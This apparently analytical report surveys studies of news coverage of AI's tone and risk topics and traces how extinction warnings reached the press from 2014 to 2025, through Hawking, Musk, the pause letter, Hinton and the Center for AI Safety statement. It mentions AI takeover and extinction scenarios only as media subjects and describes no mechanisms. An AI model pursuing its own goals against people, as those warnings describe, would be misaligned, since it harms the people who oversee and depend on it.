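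The most common issues in these articles were prejudice, with 57 mentions, and privacy, with 55. Both were also central to the techlash. Ouchchy and her colleagues suggest that the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 may explain why so many articles that year called for more public involvement. The timing and the jump in ethics coverage that Chuan and her colleagues found are consistent with this explanation, but neither group tested it.

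Criticism continued to grow after 2018. Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used a computer to find the main frames in 3,098 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and Gizmodo, covering roughly the decade to 2021. They concluded that AI had become a ubiquitous subject in the mid-2010s and that coverage had grown more critical over time. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) count Nguyen and Hekman among the few researchers to have concentrated on AI's risks. Nguyen and Hekman paid particular attention to surveillance, biased data, cybercrime and false information, so their result is more relevant to present harms than to extinction.

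Another study of these years shows how hard it can be to interpret scores from a word list. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence* used LIWC to score 7,840 articles from May 2019 to May 2021. Liberal-leaning outlets were more negative about AI than conservative-leaning ones, and coverage became more negative after a police officer killed George Floyd in May 2020. The researchers argue that the killing made people more sensitive to social bias, which liberal outlets already feared AI would magnify. That is plausible, but an article about facial recognition and the protests would also have contained words such as "killing" and "racism", which lower a LIWC score whatever the reporter thought of the software.

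Tone also depended heavily on what the AI was for. Samuel and her colleagues coded 90 British and Canadian newspaper articles about AI in health, published between July 2018 and July 2019, and classed 78 as positive and 4 as negative. Those articles appeared after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when the techlash was well under way. Frost and Carter (2020) reported a similar finding in *Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications*. Coverage of self-driving cars was more negative. *An acceptance divergence?* used automated scoring on European news about them and found that negative sentiment was the most common kind in every group of articles. This may be partly because crash reports are full of negative words.

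The studies suggest that AI coverage took up many of the techlash's subjects without becoming mainly hostile. Nielsen cites a review in which Saba Rebecca Brause and her coauthors found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of 30 studies. The way researchers collect articles may have widened the measured gap in tone between coverage of AI and coverage of the companies. Chuan and her colleagues searched for the phrase "artificial intelligence". A report on how Facebook's software spread false stories might not have used that phrase, and would then have counted as bad news about Facebook but not about AI.

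### Complaints about killer robots

Many AI researchers had a very different impression of the press. Nielsen quotes Zachary Lipton, then an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who told the *Guardian* that coverage of AI was "sensationalised crap". Researchers also objected to pictures from the *Terminator* films above articles about ordinary software. Chris Holmes described a similar experience in the House of Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report*. When a Lords report on AI was published in 2018, he said, the one line the press wanted was something like "Killer robots will destroy humanity, says Lords committee".

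Garvey and Maskal (2020) used the name "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that negative coverage, and *Terminator* imagery in particular, was to blame for public concern about AI. In *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, they scored AI news from 1956 to 2018 with Google's sentiment tool and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. This is only moderately strong evidence about bias, because the tool measures the mood of a text and not its attitude to AI. The evidence about imagery is weaker still, because the tool analyzes only words and would give an article the same score with or without a picture of the Terminator.

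Hand counts are consistent with Garvey and Maskal's result. In Chuan and her colleagues' sample, 34 of the 399 articles (about 9 per cent) had a threat from AI as their main topic. Newspapers also tended to be vague about threats to human existence and machines running out of control, and more specific about misuse, job losses and privacy. *From Skynet to Siri* (2018), a University of Delaware study of three newspapers and a cable news channel, found that the two most common frames were social progress and "Pandora's box", the story of a science that escapes its makers. Most of the stories were positive. Frightening ideas about AI were familiar in the press, but they did not set its general tone.

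Samuel and her colleagues compared researchers' impressions of the coverage with actual articles. In 2019 they interviewed 18 people who used AI in health research at British and Canadian universities. Many complained of exaggeration, some citing hype and others stories of robots replacing doctors or telling people what to do. One said that reporters treated AI as if it were "from the films rather than what it actually is". The 90 health articles contained plenty of hype but much less menace than the interviewees had described. Samuel and her colleagues think the interviewees probably had coverage of AI in general in mind. Memory may also have played a part, since a researcher is likely to remember one *Terminator* picture for longer than a dozen routine product announcements.

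People who make this complaint also assume that the comparison with the films is unfair. The blogger skluug (2022) rejected this in the post *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*. Counting articles cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about the risk itself.

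## The tone and subjects of AI coverage since ChatGPT

Newspapers wrote far more about AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their coverage has since become slightly less favourable, though most counts still find more favourable articles than unfavourable ones. Extinction is only a small part of the coverage. In a worldwide study that gave existential risk its own category, fewer than one in ten articles about AI's risks mentioned it.

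### A small fall in tone

In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) describe American coverage just before ChatGPT, based on 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022 that their students coded by hand. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 per cent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 per cent. That lead came almost entirely from the *Wall Street Journal*, which supplied nearly half the sample and stressed benefits about twice as often as costs. The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* both stressed costs more often. If the three newspapers counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42 per cent to 40.

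In the year before ChatGPT, these newspapers complained most often that AI didn't work well enough. More than half the articles said this, while only five mentioned massive job losses and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

The best evidence on tone over the following two years is a University of Vienna master's thesis, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026). Paluch used the word-counting program LIWC to score 14,752 articles from 14 American outlets. In a plan registered before the main analysis, Paluch predicted that the tone would become more positive, but it became more negative by 0.031 standard deviations a year, or about 0.22 over seven years. If someone picked one article at random from the start of 2018 and another from the end of 2024, the later one would have the more negative score about 56 per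 cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the tone had not changed.

The decline was about the same in left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. Paluch fitted one straight line through all seven years, so the figure can't show whether the decline sped up after ChatGPT. A separate comparison of the 30 days before and after ChatGPT's release found no overall change in the trend. That comparison ended in December 2022, five months before the one-sentence extinction statement, so it can't show how the warnings affected the tone.

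Paluch also split these short periods by political leaning, but the results are too erratic to rely on. In centrist outlets, for example, the trend in tone appeared to change by a quarter of a standard deviation per day when OpenAI released GPT-1, an early language model, in 2018. Over a month, that would add up to more than seven standard deviations, which is not believable and probably means there were very few articles.

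A second measure in the thesis is more relevant to extinction warnings, because they are predictions. Paluch compared how often articles used words from two lists, one for hopeful expectations about the future and one for negative expectations. The balance shifted slightly towards hope, by 0.026 standard deviations a year, mainly because of centrist outlets. If extinction warnings had taken over AI coverage by 2024, the balance should have shifted towards negative expectations instead.

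The sample probably missed some warnings, however. Paluch left out opinion pieces, where people often publish warnings under their own names. The search also required the exact phrase "artificial intelligence". As Paluch points out, later articles may have mentioned only ChatGPT or "generative AI", and the search would have missed them.

A word list can also miss a change in AI's role in a story. "AI catches fraudsters" and "Fraudsters use AI" contain nearly the same words and would get similar scores. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), two people read 400 news sentences about danger, half from before ChatGPT's release and half from after, and judged whether AI was the source of the danger. One reader said it was in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other said 31 and 67.5 per cent. This is a much larger change than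 the one Paluch found, though it applies only to sentences that mentioned danger.

The increase came largely from sentences about particular misuses, such as fraud using AI. Sentences about very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, to about 30 per cent of the later sample. That group would include vague remarks about AI as a danger to humanity as well as other vague worries, so extinction warnings may explain some of its growth.

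AI coverage on technology websites became less neutral after 2022, as both the positive and negative shares of the average article grew. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (Jain and Ranganathan, 2025) used a language model to score the sentiment of 22,230 articles published up to July 2024 by ten sites, including TechCrunch, *Wired* and The Verge. Coverage was more positive than negative overall, except at Gizmodo. The least positive year in the series was 2017, the year of the techlash scandals.

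The monthly figures vary a great deal. In April 2024, 67 per cent of the average article was positive, but by July more than half was negative. Journalists at ten publications are unlikely to have changed their minds about AI in three months. The long-run averages are therefore more reliable than a comparison of two single months, which could show almost any trend.

*Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study, also found more criticism in AI coverage than the usual complaints about hype would suggest. It examined the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023.

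The newest figures come from CARMA, a company that sells media monitoring. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) reports that 47 per cent of the coverage CARMA analysed in the first half of 2026 was positive, down from 57 per cent in 2025, while the negative share rose from 13 to 28 per cent. Sanchis attributes the change to stories about cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, jobs and AI in warfare. CARMA wrote the report for public relations departments and gives little detail about how it scored the articles, so the figures are only weak evidence. If they are roughly right, coverage became much more negative in the months before Jacob Coxon's resignation in September.

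### Why the headline studies disagree

Two studies of the tone of headlines reached very different results. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) covers 7,989 headlines from four months around ChatGPT's early success, of which about 43 per cent were positive, 38 per cent neutral and 19 per cent negative. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3 per cent were positive, 5.1 per cent negative and about 77 per cent neither.

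The drop in both positive and negative headlines is more likely to reflect different definitions of "neutral" in the two studies than a collapse of both praise and criticism of AI within two years. A program that calls a headline positive if it contains one cheerful word will find far fewer neutral headlines than a stricter program. The ratio of positive to negative headlines depends less on that definition. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones in both studies, by about 2.3 to 1 in the earlier one and 3.6 to 1 in the later one.

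Word lists can also be biased by the name of the subject. The earlier study used VADER, a tool that scores individual words and adds them up. If such a list counts "intelligence" as a positive word, the phrase "artificial intelligence" raises the score of every headline that contains it.

The tone a study measures depends as much on which headlines it includes as on how it scores them. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* found five main themes. One was stocks and investment, and another was market growth and forecasts. A headline such as "Chip maker's shares soar on AI demand" is good news for shareholders but doesn't tell readers whether AI is safe or useful. Financial sites publish many such headlines, so a sample that includes them will look positive even if the general news pages do not.

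The Danish business press shows the same effect more clearly. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) hand-coded the headlines and subheadings of 498 articles from 2025, classing 47 per cent as positive, 32 per cent as neutral and 21 per cent as negative. Trade publications were more favourable than national news media, which wrote more about employees and regulation. The three journalists included only articles that linked AI to a Danish company. A report that a scientist feared for humanity's survival would not have qualified, so their figures don't measure extinction coverage in Denmark.

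Rutgers University's *AI-Phobia and Fear Sentiment Propagation by AI News* gives a much gloomier impression. The researchers started from the view that fear and confusion about AI are already widespread, and examined nearly 70,000 headlines to find out what the news contributed. They looked for fear, whereas the other researchers measured the balance of positive and negative headlines. Both findings could be true of the same newspapers. If 5.1 per cent of 70,000 headlines were negative, that would still be about 3,600, enough for a study of frightening news.

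Fear and negativity also differ. "Chatbot maker misses its sales target" is a negative headline, but it would frighten only investors. "AI now writes better than most graduates" would probably score as positive but may alarm a graduate who hopes to write for a living. A count of fearful headlines means little unless the researchers say how they handled such cases.

### Which risks the press writes about

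Allaham and colleagues provide the most detailed breakdown of subjects. They searched for online articles published in English between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used 40 search terms, from "chatbot" to "predictive policing", rather than relying on the phrase "artificial intelligence". After removing press releases and news aggregators, they downloaded 31,252 articles, only 17.5 per cent of those they had found, mostly because the others had disappeared or were behind a paywall.

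They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, pick out the articles that described an effect of AI and list every negative effect in each one. It found at least one harm or risk in 12,385 articles, about 40 per cent of the total. GPT-4o then put each harm into one of seven categories from a risk list compiled at MIT. The researchers checked this step against 300 examples they had classified themselves, and its classifications agreed well with theirs, with a score of 0.90 out of 1.

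The table shows how many of the 12,385 articles mentioned each kind of risk. One article could mention several, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent.

| Kind of risk (per cent of risk articles) | All | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy, society and environment | 36 | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious use | 33 | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
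| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| Safety, failures and limitations of AI systems | 19 | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 19 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 15 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 9 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

The largest category includes job losses, inequality, the concentration of power in a few companies, weak regulation and the energy that data centres use. Malicious use covers fraud, propaganda, cyberattacks and weapons. Critics of extinction coverage call most of these present harms, and the press was clearly still covering them. This doesn't establish whether extinction warnings distracted from present harms, which might have received even more attention if nobody had mentioned extinction.

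The differences between countries are larger than chance would produce, except for privacy, though their meaning is less clear. South African articles mentioned economic and social risks most often, which Allaham and colleagues suggest reflects the importance of social justice there. But the *Daily Maverick* website supplied 72 per cent of the South African articles, and the *Jerusalem Post* supplied 71 per cent of the Israeli ones. India's sample came from four sites. A change of editor at one newspaper could have altered a whole country's figures. The American sample, with 7,983 articles from 69 sites, is much more reliable.

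### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

The American sample was large enough for Allaham and colleagues to compare outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Malicious use appeared in 43 per cent of the risk articles from right-leaning outlets, such as the Daily Caller and Hot Air, and in 36 per cent of those from left-leaning outlets, such as *Slate* and Vox. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 per cent of risk articles on the right and 25 per cent on the left. Economic, social and environmental risks appeared in 26 per cent on the right, compared with 35 to 40 per cent in every other group of outlets.

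Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but they meant something different by it. They complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, or that chatbots favoured left-wing views. Left-leaning outlets wrote about algorithms that refused mortgages to people of colour, and about police who arrested a pregnant woman after facial recognition software misidentified her. The MIT list counts both kinds of article as discrimination.

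The safety category had a similar split. Left-leaning outlets mostly wrote about AI that didn't work properly, such as chatbots with easily broken safeguards. Right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI powerful enough to cause mass harm, and one article described a catastrophe that could "annihilate" humankind. This suggests that extinction was a bigger part of AI safety coverage on the right before 2025. But Allaham and colleagues illustrate the difference with quotations rather than counts, and only about 460 of the American articles came from outlets they classed as right-leaning. The comparison also leaves out the centre-right group, which includes *Forbes*, *Fortune* and Fox Business and published about four times as many articles.

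Political leaning therefore seems to have affected which risks outlets covered more than it affected their general tone. Paluch's tone scores, which cover a longer period that includes this one, fell at about the same rate on the left and the right.

### How much coverage is about extinction

The MIT list has no category for extinction. Stories about AI that pursues its own goals or has dangerous abilities fall under "safety, failures and limitations", a category that appeared in 2,366 articles, or 19 per cent of the articles about risks and under 8 per cent of all 31,252 AI articles. The same category includes self-driving cars that misread the road, chatbots that make mistakes and programs whose decisions nobody can explain, so the share about extinction must be considerably lower.

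These figures are an imperfect upper limit. An article about terrorists using AI to design a virus that kills everyone would probably count as malicious use instead. GPT-4o may also have missed some warnings in the first step, because the researchers asked it for effects of AI systems, and extinction hasn't happened.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compares coverage of AI's risks in six regions and has a separate category for existential risks. In North America, 6.7 per cent of this coverage mentioned existential risks, 50.9 per cent mentioned risks to society, and 32.9 per cent mentioned legal risks and threats to people's rights. Europe and the Middle East had the highest share for existential risks, at 9 per cent.

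These percentages, too, leave out articles that reported no harm. If about 40 per cent of AI articles mention a harm, as Allaham and colleagues found, then existential risks appeared in about 3 per cent of all AI articles in North America. The estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different samples. It also counts articles that mention existential risk only in passing, so the share with extinction as the main subject would be smaller.

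*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) also found that extinction was one subject among many, but gives no figure for it. The researchers analysed 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024, using a program to find groups of words that appear in similar contexts. They then named each group. One of the news topics was "X-risk Campaigns", short for existential risk campaigns. Others in their published selection include surgery, smart home devices, customer service and the Hollywood strike.

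The words closest to "X-risk Campaigns" included both "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons". The program had apparently mixed warnings about extinction with the campaign to ban killer robots, which is mainly about weapons that armies could build now. Anyone who measured extinction coverage by the size of that topic would overestimate it.

Anthis and colleagues also analysed 1.4 million posts by verified accounts on Twitter, now X. The program identified a clearer "Existential Risk" topic in these posts, with words such as "wipe out" and "take over". The posts were generally more about AI's effects on society, while newspaper articles were more about particular products and components. This may help explain why people who follow AI on social media have a different impression of the debate from newspaper readers.

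Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues proposed four narratives about AI: existential risk, immediate societal risks, balanced risks, and effective accelerationism (the view that people should develop AI as fast as possible). Sorting articles by their main narrative could give a better answer than the studies by risk category. Those studies count an article about jobs that mentions extinction in its last paragraph under both topics, while sorting by main narrative would count it only under jobs.

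CARMA's figures for 2026 show a similar pattern. The company tracked 16 narratives, including "AI as an existential threat". According to Sanchis, the four most common in the first half of the year were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and an AI arms race. Among the risks, loss of human oversight was the leading concern in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it in 2026.

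### Whether extinction warnings "dominate"

Extinction warnings did not dominate AI coverage by volume in the period that researchers have studied in detail, which ends in 2024. CARMA's figures suggest that they still did not in June 2026. Even among articles about what could go wrong with AI, far fewer were about extinction than about AI's effects on society.

Extinction could still have led the news for a few days or weeks. Most of the studies report averages over a year or more, in which such a peak almost disappears. Suppose a group of newspapers usually publishes 1,000 articles about AI a month, 30 of them about extinction. After a dramatic resignation, they publish 2,000 in one month, including 600 about extinction. Extinction might well be the biggest AI story of that month, with 30 per cent of the coverage, but its share for the year would be only about 7 per cent.

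The claim can also be about prominence, which these counts don't measure. They give the *Daily Mail*'s front page of May 2023 the same weight as a short item about a software company's quarterly results, although far more people will have noticed the front page. Weiss-Blatt, who wrote about the techlash, makes a complaint of this kind about what she calls "AI panic". According to Nielsen, she objects that some journalists emphasise possible extinction and so draw attention away from current problems. That could be true of headlines and opening paragraphs even if only 3 per cent of articles mention extinction. The front pages of 2023 show that it was sometimes the most prominent AI story of the day, but nobody has measured how often.

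No comparable count covers September 2026. CARMA's data, the most recent, stop at the end of June, ten weeks before Coxon resigned. Fox News's headline that extinction warnings "dominate" may have been accurate about cable television that week. To test it, researchers would need to collect all the AI stories from September and from an ordinary earlier month, and record which ones led the broadcast or the front page.

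## How extinction warnings became news, 2014 to 2025

Extinction warnings reached the news in bursts. Someone famous said that AI could end humanity, or a group of experts signed a statement, and many outlets repeated the same few words for a few days. The wording often changed between the original warning and the headline. Journalists made some warnings starker, but in the most widely reported case of 2023 the organisers had already done so.

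### Hawking and Musk in 2014

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a long academic book about what might happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it in the journal *Futures* about a year later. By then two celebrities had brought the subject to a much larger audience.

In May 2014 Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about AI, to ask in The Independent whether people were taking the technology seriously enough. The headline named only Hawking, omitting Stuart Russell, the one AI researcher among the four.

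Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", a remark repeated in Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. On 24 October, an audience member at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked him about AI. He answered that if he were to guess at our biggest existential threat, "it's probably that". The headline of Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) called AI humanity's "Biggest Existential Threat", omitting that Musk was guessing and had said "probably". International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* compared the threat he described with two of the main fears of that autumn. Musk had also compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", which ITPro changed to "the devil" in *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'*.

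Hawking gave his best-known warning on 2 December, when the BBC asked him about the new software he used to communicate, which involved a basic form of AI. He replied that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's headline, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, kept "could" but dropped "full", the word that separated the AI he feared from the primitive AI of the day, which he had called very useful. For balance, the BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who had created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter expected AI to be a positive force, but even he thought that a machine cleverer than people might "conceivably" destroy them.

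Neither Hawking nor Musk did research on AI or presented new evidence. Reporters covered the warnings largely because of who gave them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, for example, compares Musk to Iron Man and says that when such a pioneer worries about AI, "the world listens".

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, made public the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 28 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute's website dates the letter 22 March. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

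The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. The closest passage is a question about whether to develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Other questions are about propaganda and job losses. The signatories wrote that they did not want to stop AI development in general, and ended by looking forward to "a long AI summer".

Fortune (2023) began its report with Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and used the word "ban" in the web address. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, the Future of Life Institute denied that it wanted a ban on all AI research. It said its staff had written the letter in consultation with Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several other organisations, and that the remaining signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. By this account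 Musk, whose name led much of the coverage, had no part in writing the letter. However, his foundation had given the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute's embargo ended, and pranksters added false signatures, including those of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Xi Jinping, the president of China. Within days, reporters therefore also had a story about whether the list of signatories was genuine.

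The first footnote of the letter calling for an AI pause cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of large language models, as evidence that AI posed profound risks. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, responded on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*. They objected that the letter's useful recommendations were lost among "fearmongering and AI hype". They argued that talk of powerful digital minds makes people trust chatbots too much and shifts responsibility from companies to machines. They listed harms that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers, taking artists' work without payment and concentrating power in a few hands. They were also dismayed by the "positive media coverage" the letter had received.

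Gebru and colleagues exaggerated when they claimed that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. It covered propaganda and jobs, and included a call for watermarks to identify synthetic media, a measure they had also proposed and still supported. But they were right that it did not mention artists or the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies.

Their complaint about positive coverage was also soon out of date, as Reuters put the critics first in its headline, *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. One critic, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also said it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4.

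The Future of Life Institute answered both points. It said a regulator could limit the amount of computation used to train a system, which most researchers regard as a good proxy for the system's power. On present harms, it said that bias, misinformation and damage to the environment were "also deeply concerning" and that the two sets of problems were "not mutually exclusive". It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for arms control. This was a reasonable defence of the institute's record, but it appeared in a question-and-answer page that far fewer people would have seen than the letter.

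### Laughter at the White House

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did not sign, because he thought the letter understated the danger. On 29 March he published an essay in TIME headlined "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". He wrote that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He added that if AI researchers had to meet even the safety standards for a road bridge, "the entire field would be shut down tomorrow". He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, and thought governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it.

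Peter Doocy of Fox News raised the essay at the White House press briefing the next day. *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (White House, 2023) shows that he first asked about the pause letter and got an answer about the administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights". He then read out the line about everyone dying and asked Jean-Pierre whether she agreed "that does not sound good". People in the room laughed. "It sounds crazy," Doocy said. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre answered that there was "a comprehensive process in place" and thanked him for the drama. Another reporter, returning to the arrest of an American journalist in Russia, apologised for raising "a little more serious topic".

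Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*, reported the exchange for *The Independent* on 1 April. In three days, Yudkowsky's claim had gone from an essay to a question to a headline about the reaction to that question. The headline referred only to "AI development" and left out the main condition of his claim, that the AI be superhuman.

*Time* has since softened the essay's headline but not its picture. The magazine's page of his articles, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, lists the essay as "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough", with an image of a mushroom cloud.

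### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton was much harder to laugh at, because he had helped invent the methods behind ChatGPT and had given up a job at Google. The *New York Times* broke the story on 1 May 2023 and called him "The Godfather of A.I." in the headline. He told the paper he used to think AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. Many of his other worries were about the near future, including false images, lost jobs and people using AI to do harm.

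On Twitter the same day, Hinton objected that the article implied he had left Google to criticise it. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had behaved responsibly. A famous scientist who turns on his employer is a more familiar story than one who leaves on good terms and fears the whole field, including his own work.

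Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected to the warning itself. They wrote on 15 May that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". They pointed out that many experts had been warning for years about AI risks that were "real and here now". They were partly complaining about whom the press listened to. Researchers who had documented biased software for years had rarely received as much attention as Hinton got in a week.

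### Twenty-two words

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released its one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May 2023. The statement avoided most of the pause letter's problems, perhaps because the center had learned from them.

The extinction statement was only 22 words long, so any outlet could print it in full. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) did so, and noted that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. A reporter covering the pause letter had to decide which part of several hundred words to quote, and could easily choose badly.

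The brevity also made the statement easier to sign. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), in the *New York Times*, reported that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said the aim was to unite experts who disagreed about the exact risks or the remedies. A long list of proposed measures, he told Roose, "dilutes the message". Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had refused to sign the pause letter, O'Brien noted, and had rejected a voluntary pause. The new statement did not ask for a pause, so Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic could sign it and continue training their models.

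The statement was also newsworthy because of who signed it. More than 350 people did, including Hinton and Bengio, who had shared computing's most prestigious prize. Some were executives of AI companies, and Roose pointed out how unusual it was for them to warn about a technology they were "furiously racing" to build. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) groups the signatories by what they are known for, listing, for example, the two most cited computer scientists and those who wrote the standard textbook on AI. The center had confirmed each signature by email or in person, so reporters had no fake signature, such as Xi Jinping's, to write about.

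The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war gave readers a sense of scale and was almost a headline in itself. Few readers in 2023 could picture a machine taking over, but they had just lived through a pandemic and were reading about Russian nuclear threats.

The statement's reference to other risks changed most when reporters retold it. The signatories had said that reducing the risk should be a priority "alongside" other large risks, which does not mean that the risks are equally great. Yet Roose wrote that AI should be considered a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars. Bove (2023) used "on par with" in the *Fortune* article *Sam Altman and other technologists warn*. Zahn (2023) wrote in the ABC News article *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'* that the risk was "like" those dangers, and referred to the threat of "mass extinction".

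The center itself made this change, in a press release with the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". It published the release on the same day as the statement, so the stronger wording did not originate with journalists.

The statement was openly meant to attract attention. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online post announcing its release, expresses the hope that it will bring the subject "further into the overton window", the range of opinions people can voice in public without seeming ridiculous. Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced their fears only in private. It quickly succeeded in making the subject more respectable. At the end of March, reporters had laughed at the idea of everyone dying, but two months later the *New York Times* was reporting the possibility seriously.

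The statement's brevity also made its claim hard to examine. It did not say how AI might cause extinction, and Roose remarked that researchers sometimes "stop short of explaining how that would happen". Sceptical reporters therefore had no mechanism to ask other experts about, so most of the argument that followed was about whether people should be discussing extinction at all.

### Tomorrow's doomsday and today's risks

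Within hours, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* treated the statement as hype. In June, European AI researchers made a more careful objection in The Conversation's *Let’s focus on AI’s tangible risks rather than speculating about its potential*. They argued that a system more intelligent than people at everything was even more speculative than one that only matched them, while existing software was already affecting people on social media and at work.

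*Nature* was the most prestigious publication to take this view. Its editorial at the end of June was headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". A week later the *Washington Post* ran an article about students who had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse".

Hendrycks had already answered part of this. In the press release he named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, and said that industry and governments also needed to confront the threat to human existence. The Center for AI Safety also called it "crucial" to address harms people were already suffering. Readers who saw only the 22-word statement would not have known any of this.

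Huw Price and Matthew Connelly (2023) gave a longer reply in July, in *Nature and the Machines*. Price had helped to lead a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, and Connelly was then its director. They thought it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at once. They also pointed out that some of the risks are connected. If addictive apps damage people's mental health, for example, society will be less able to deal with other threats.

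Price and Connelly's main argument was that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in 1986, engineers warned that its rubber seals might fail in the cold, but their managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing seven people. Price and Connelly estimated that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might kill everyone. They argued that the editors of *Nature* could not possibly know that the danger was small enough to dismiss, though they did not claim that it was real.

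This is a strong reply to the charge of fearmongering, but a weaker one to the complaint about attention. A society can worry about two things at once, but a front page has only one lead story and politicians have limited time. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether extinction stories reduce concern about present harms.

In August 2023 two doctoral students, Brauner and Chan, tried to reconcile the two camps. They argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *Time*, that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. By then people on both sides were asking for more action on present harms, but they disagreed about whether to talk about extinction as well.

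### A quieter year and a noisy autumn

Attention to extinction probably fell in 2024, but the evidence is indirect. That February, the Future of Life Institute organised another open letter with the Elders, a group of former statesmen. "Ungoverned AI" came last in its list of threats, after the climate crisis, pandemics and nuclear weapons. The letter has 2,672 signatures, compared with 31,810 for the pause letter. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. None of this evidence is a count of articles, and press coverage may not have fallen with political interest.

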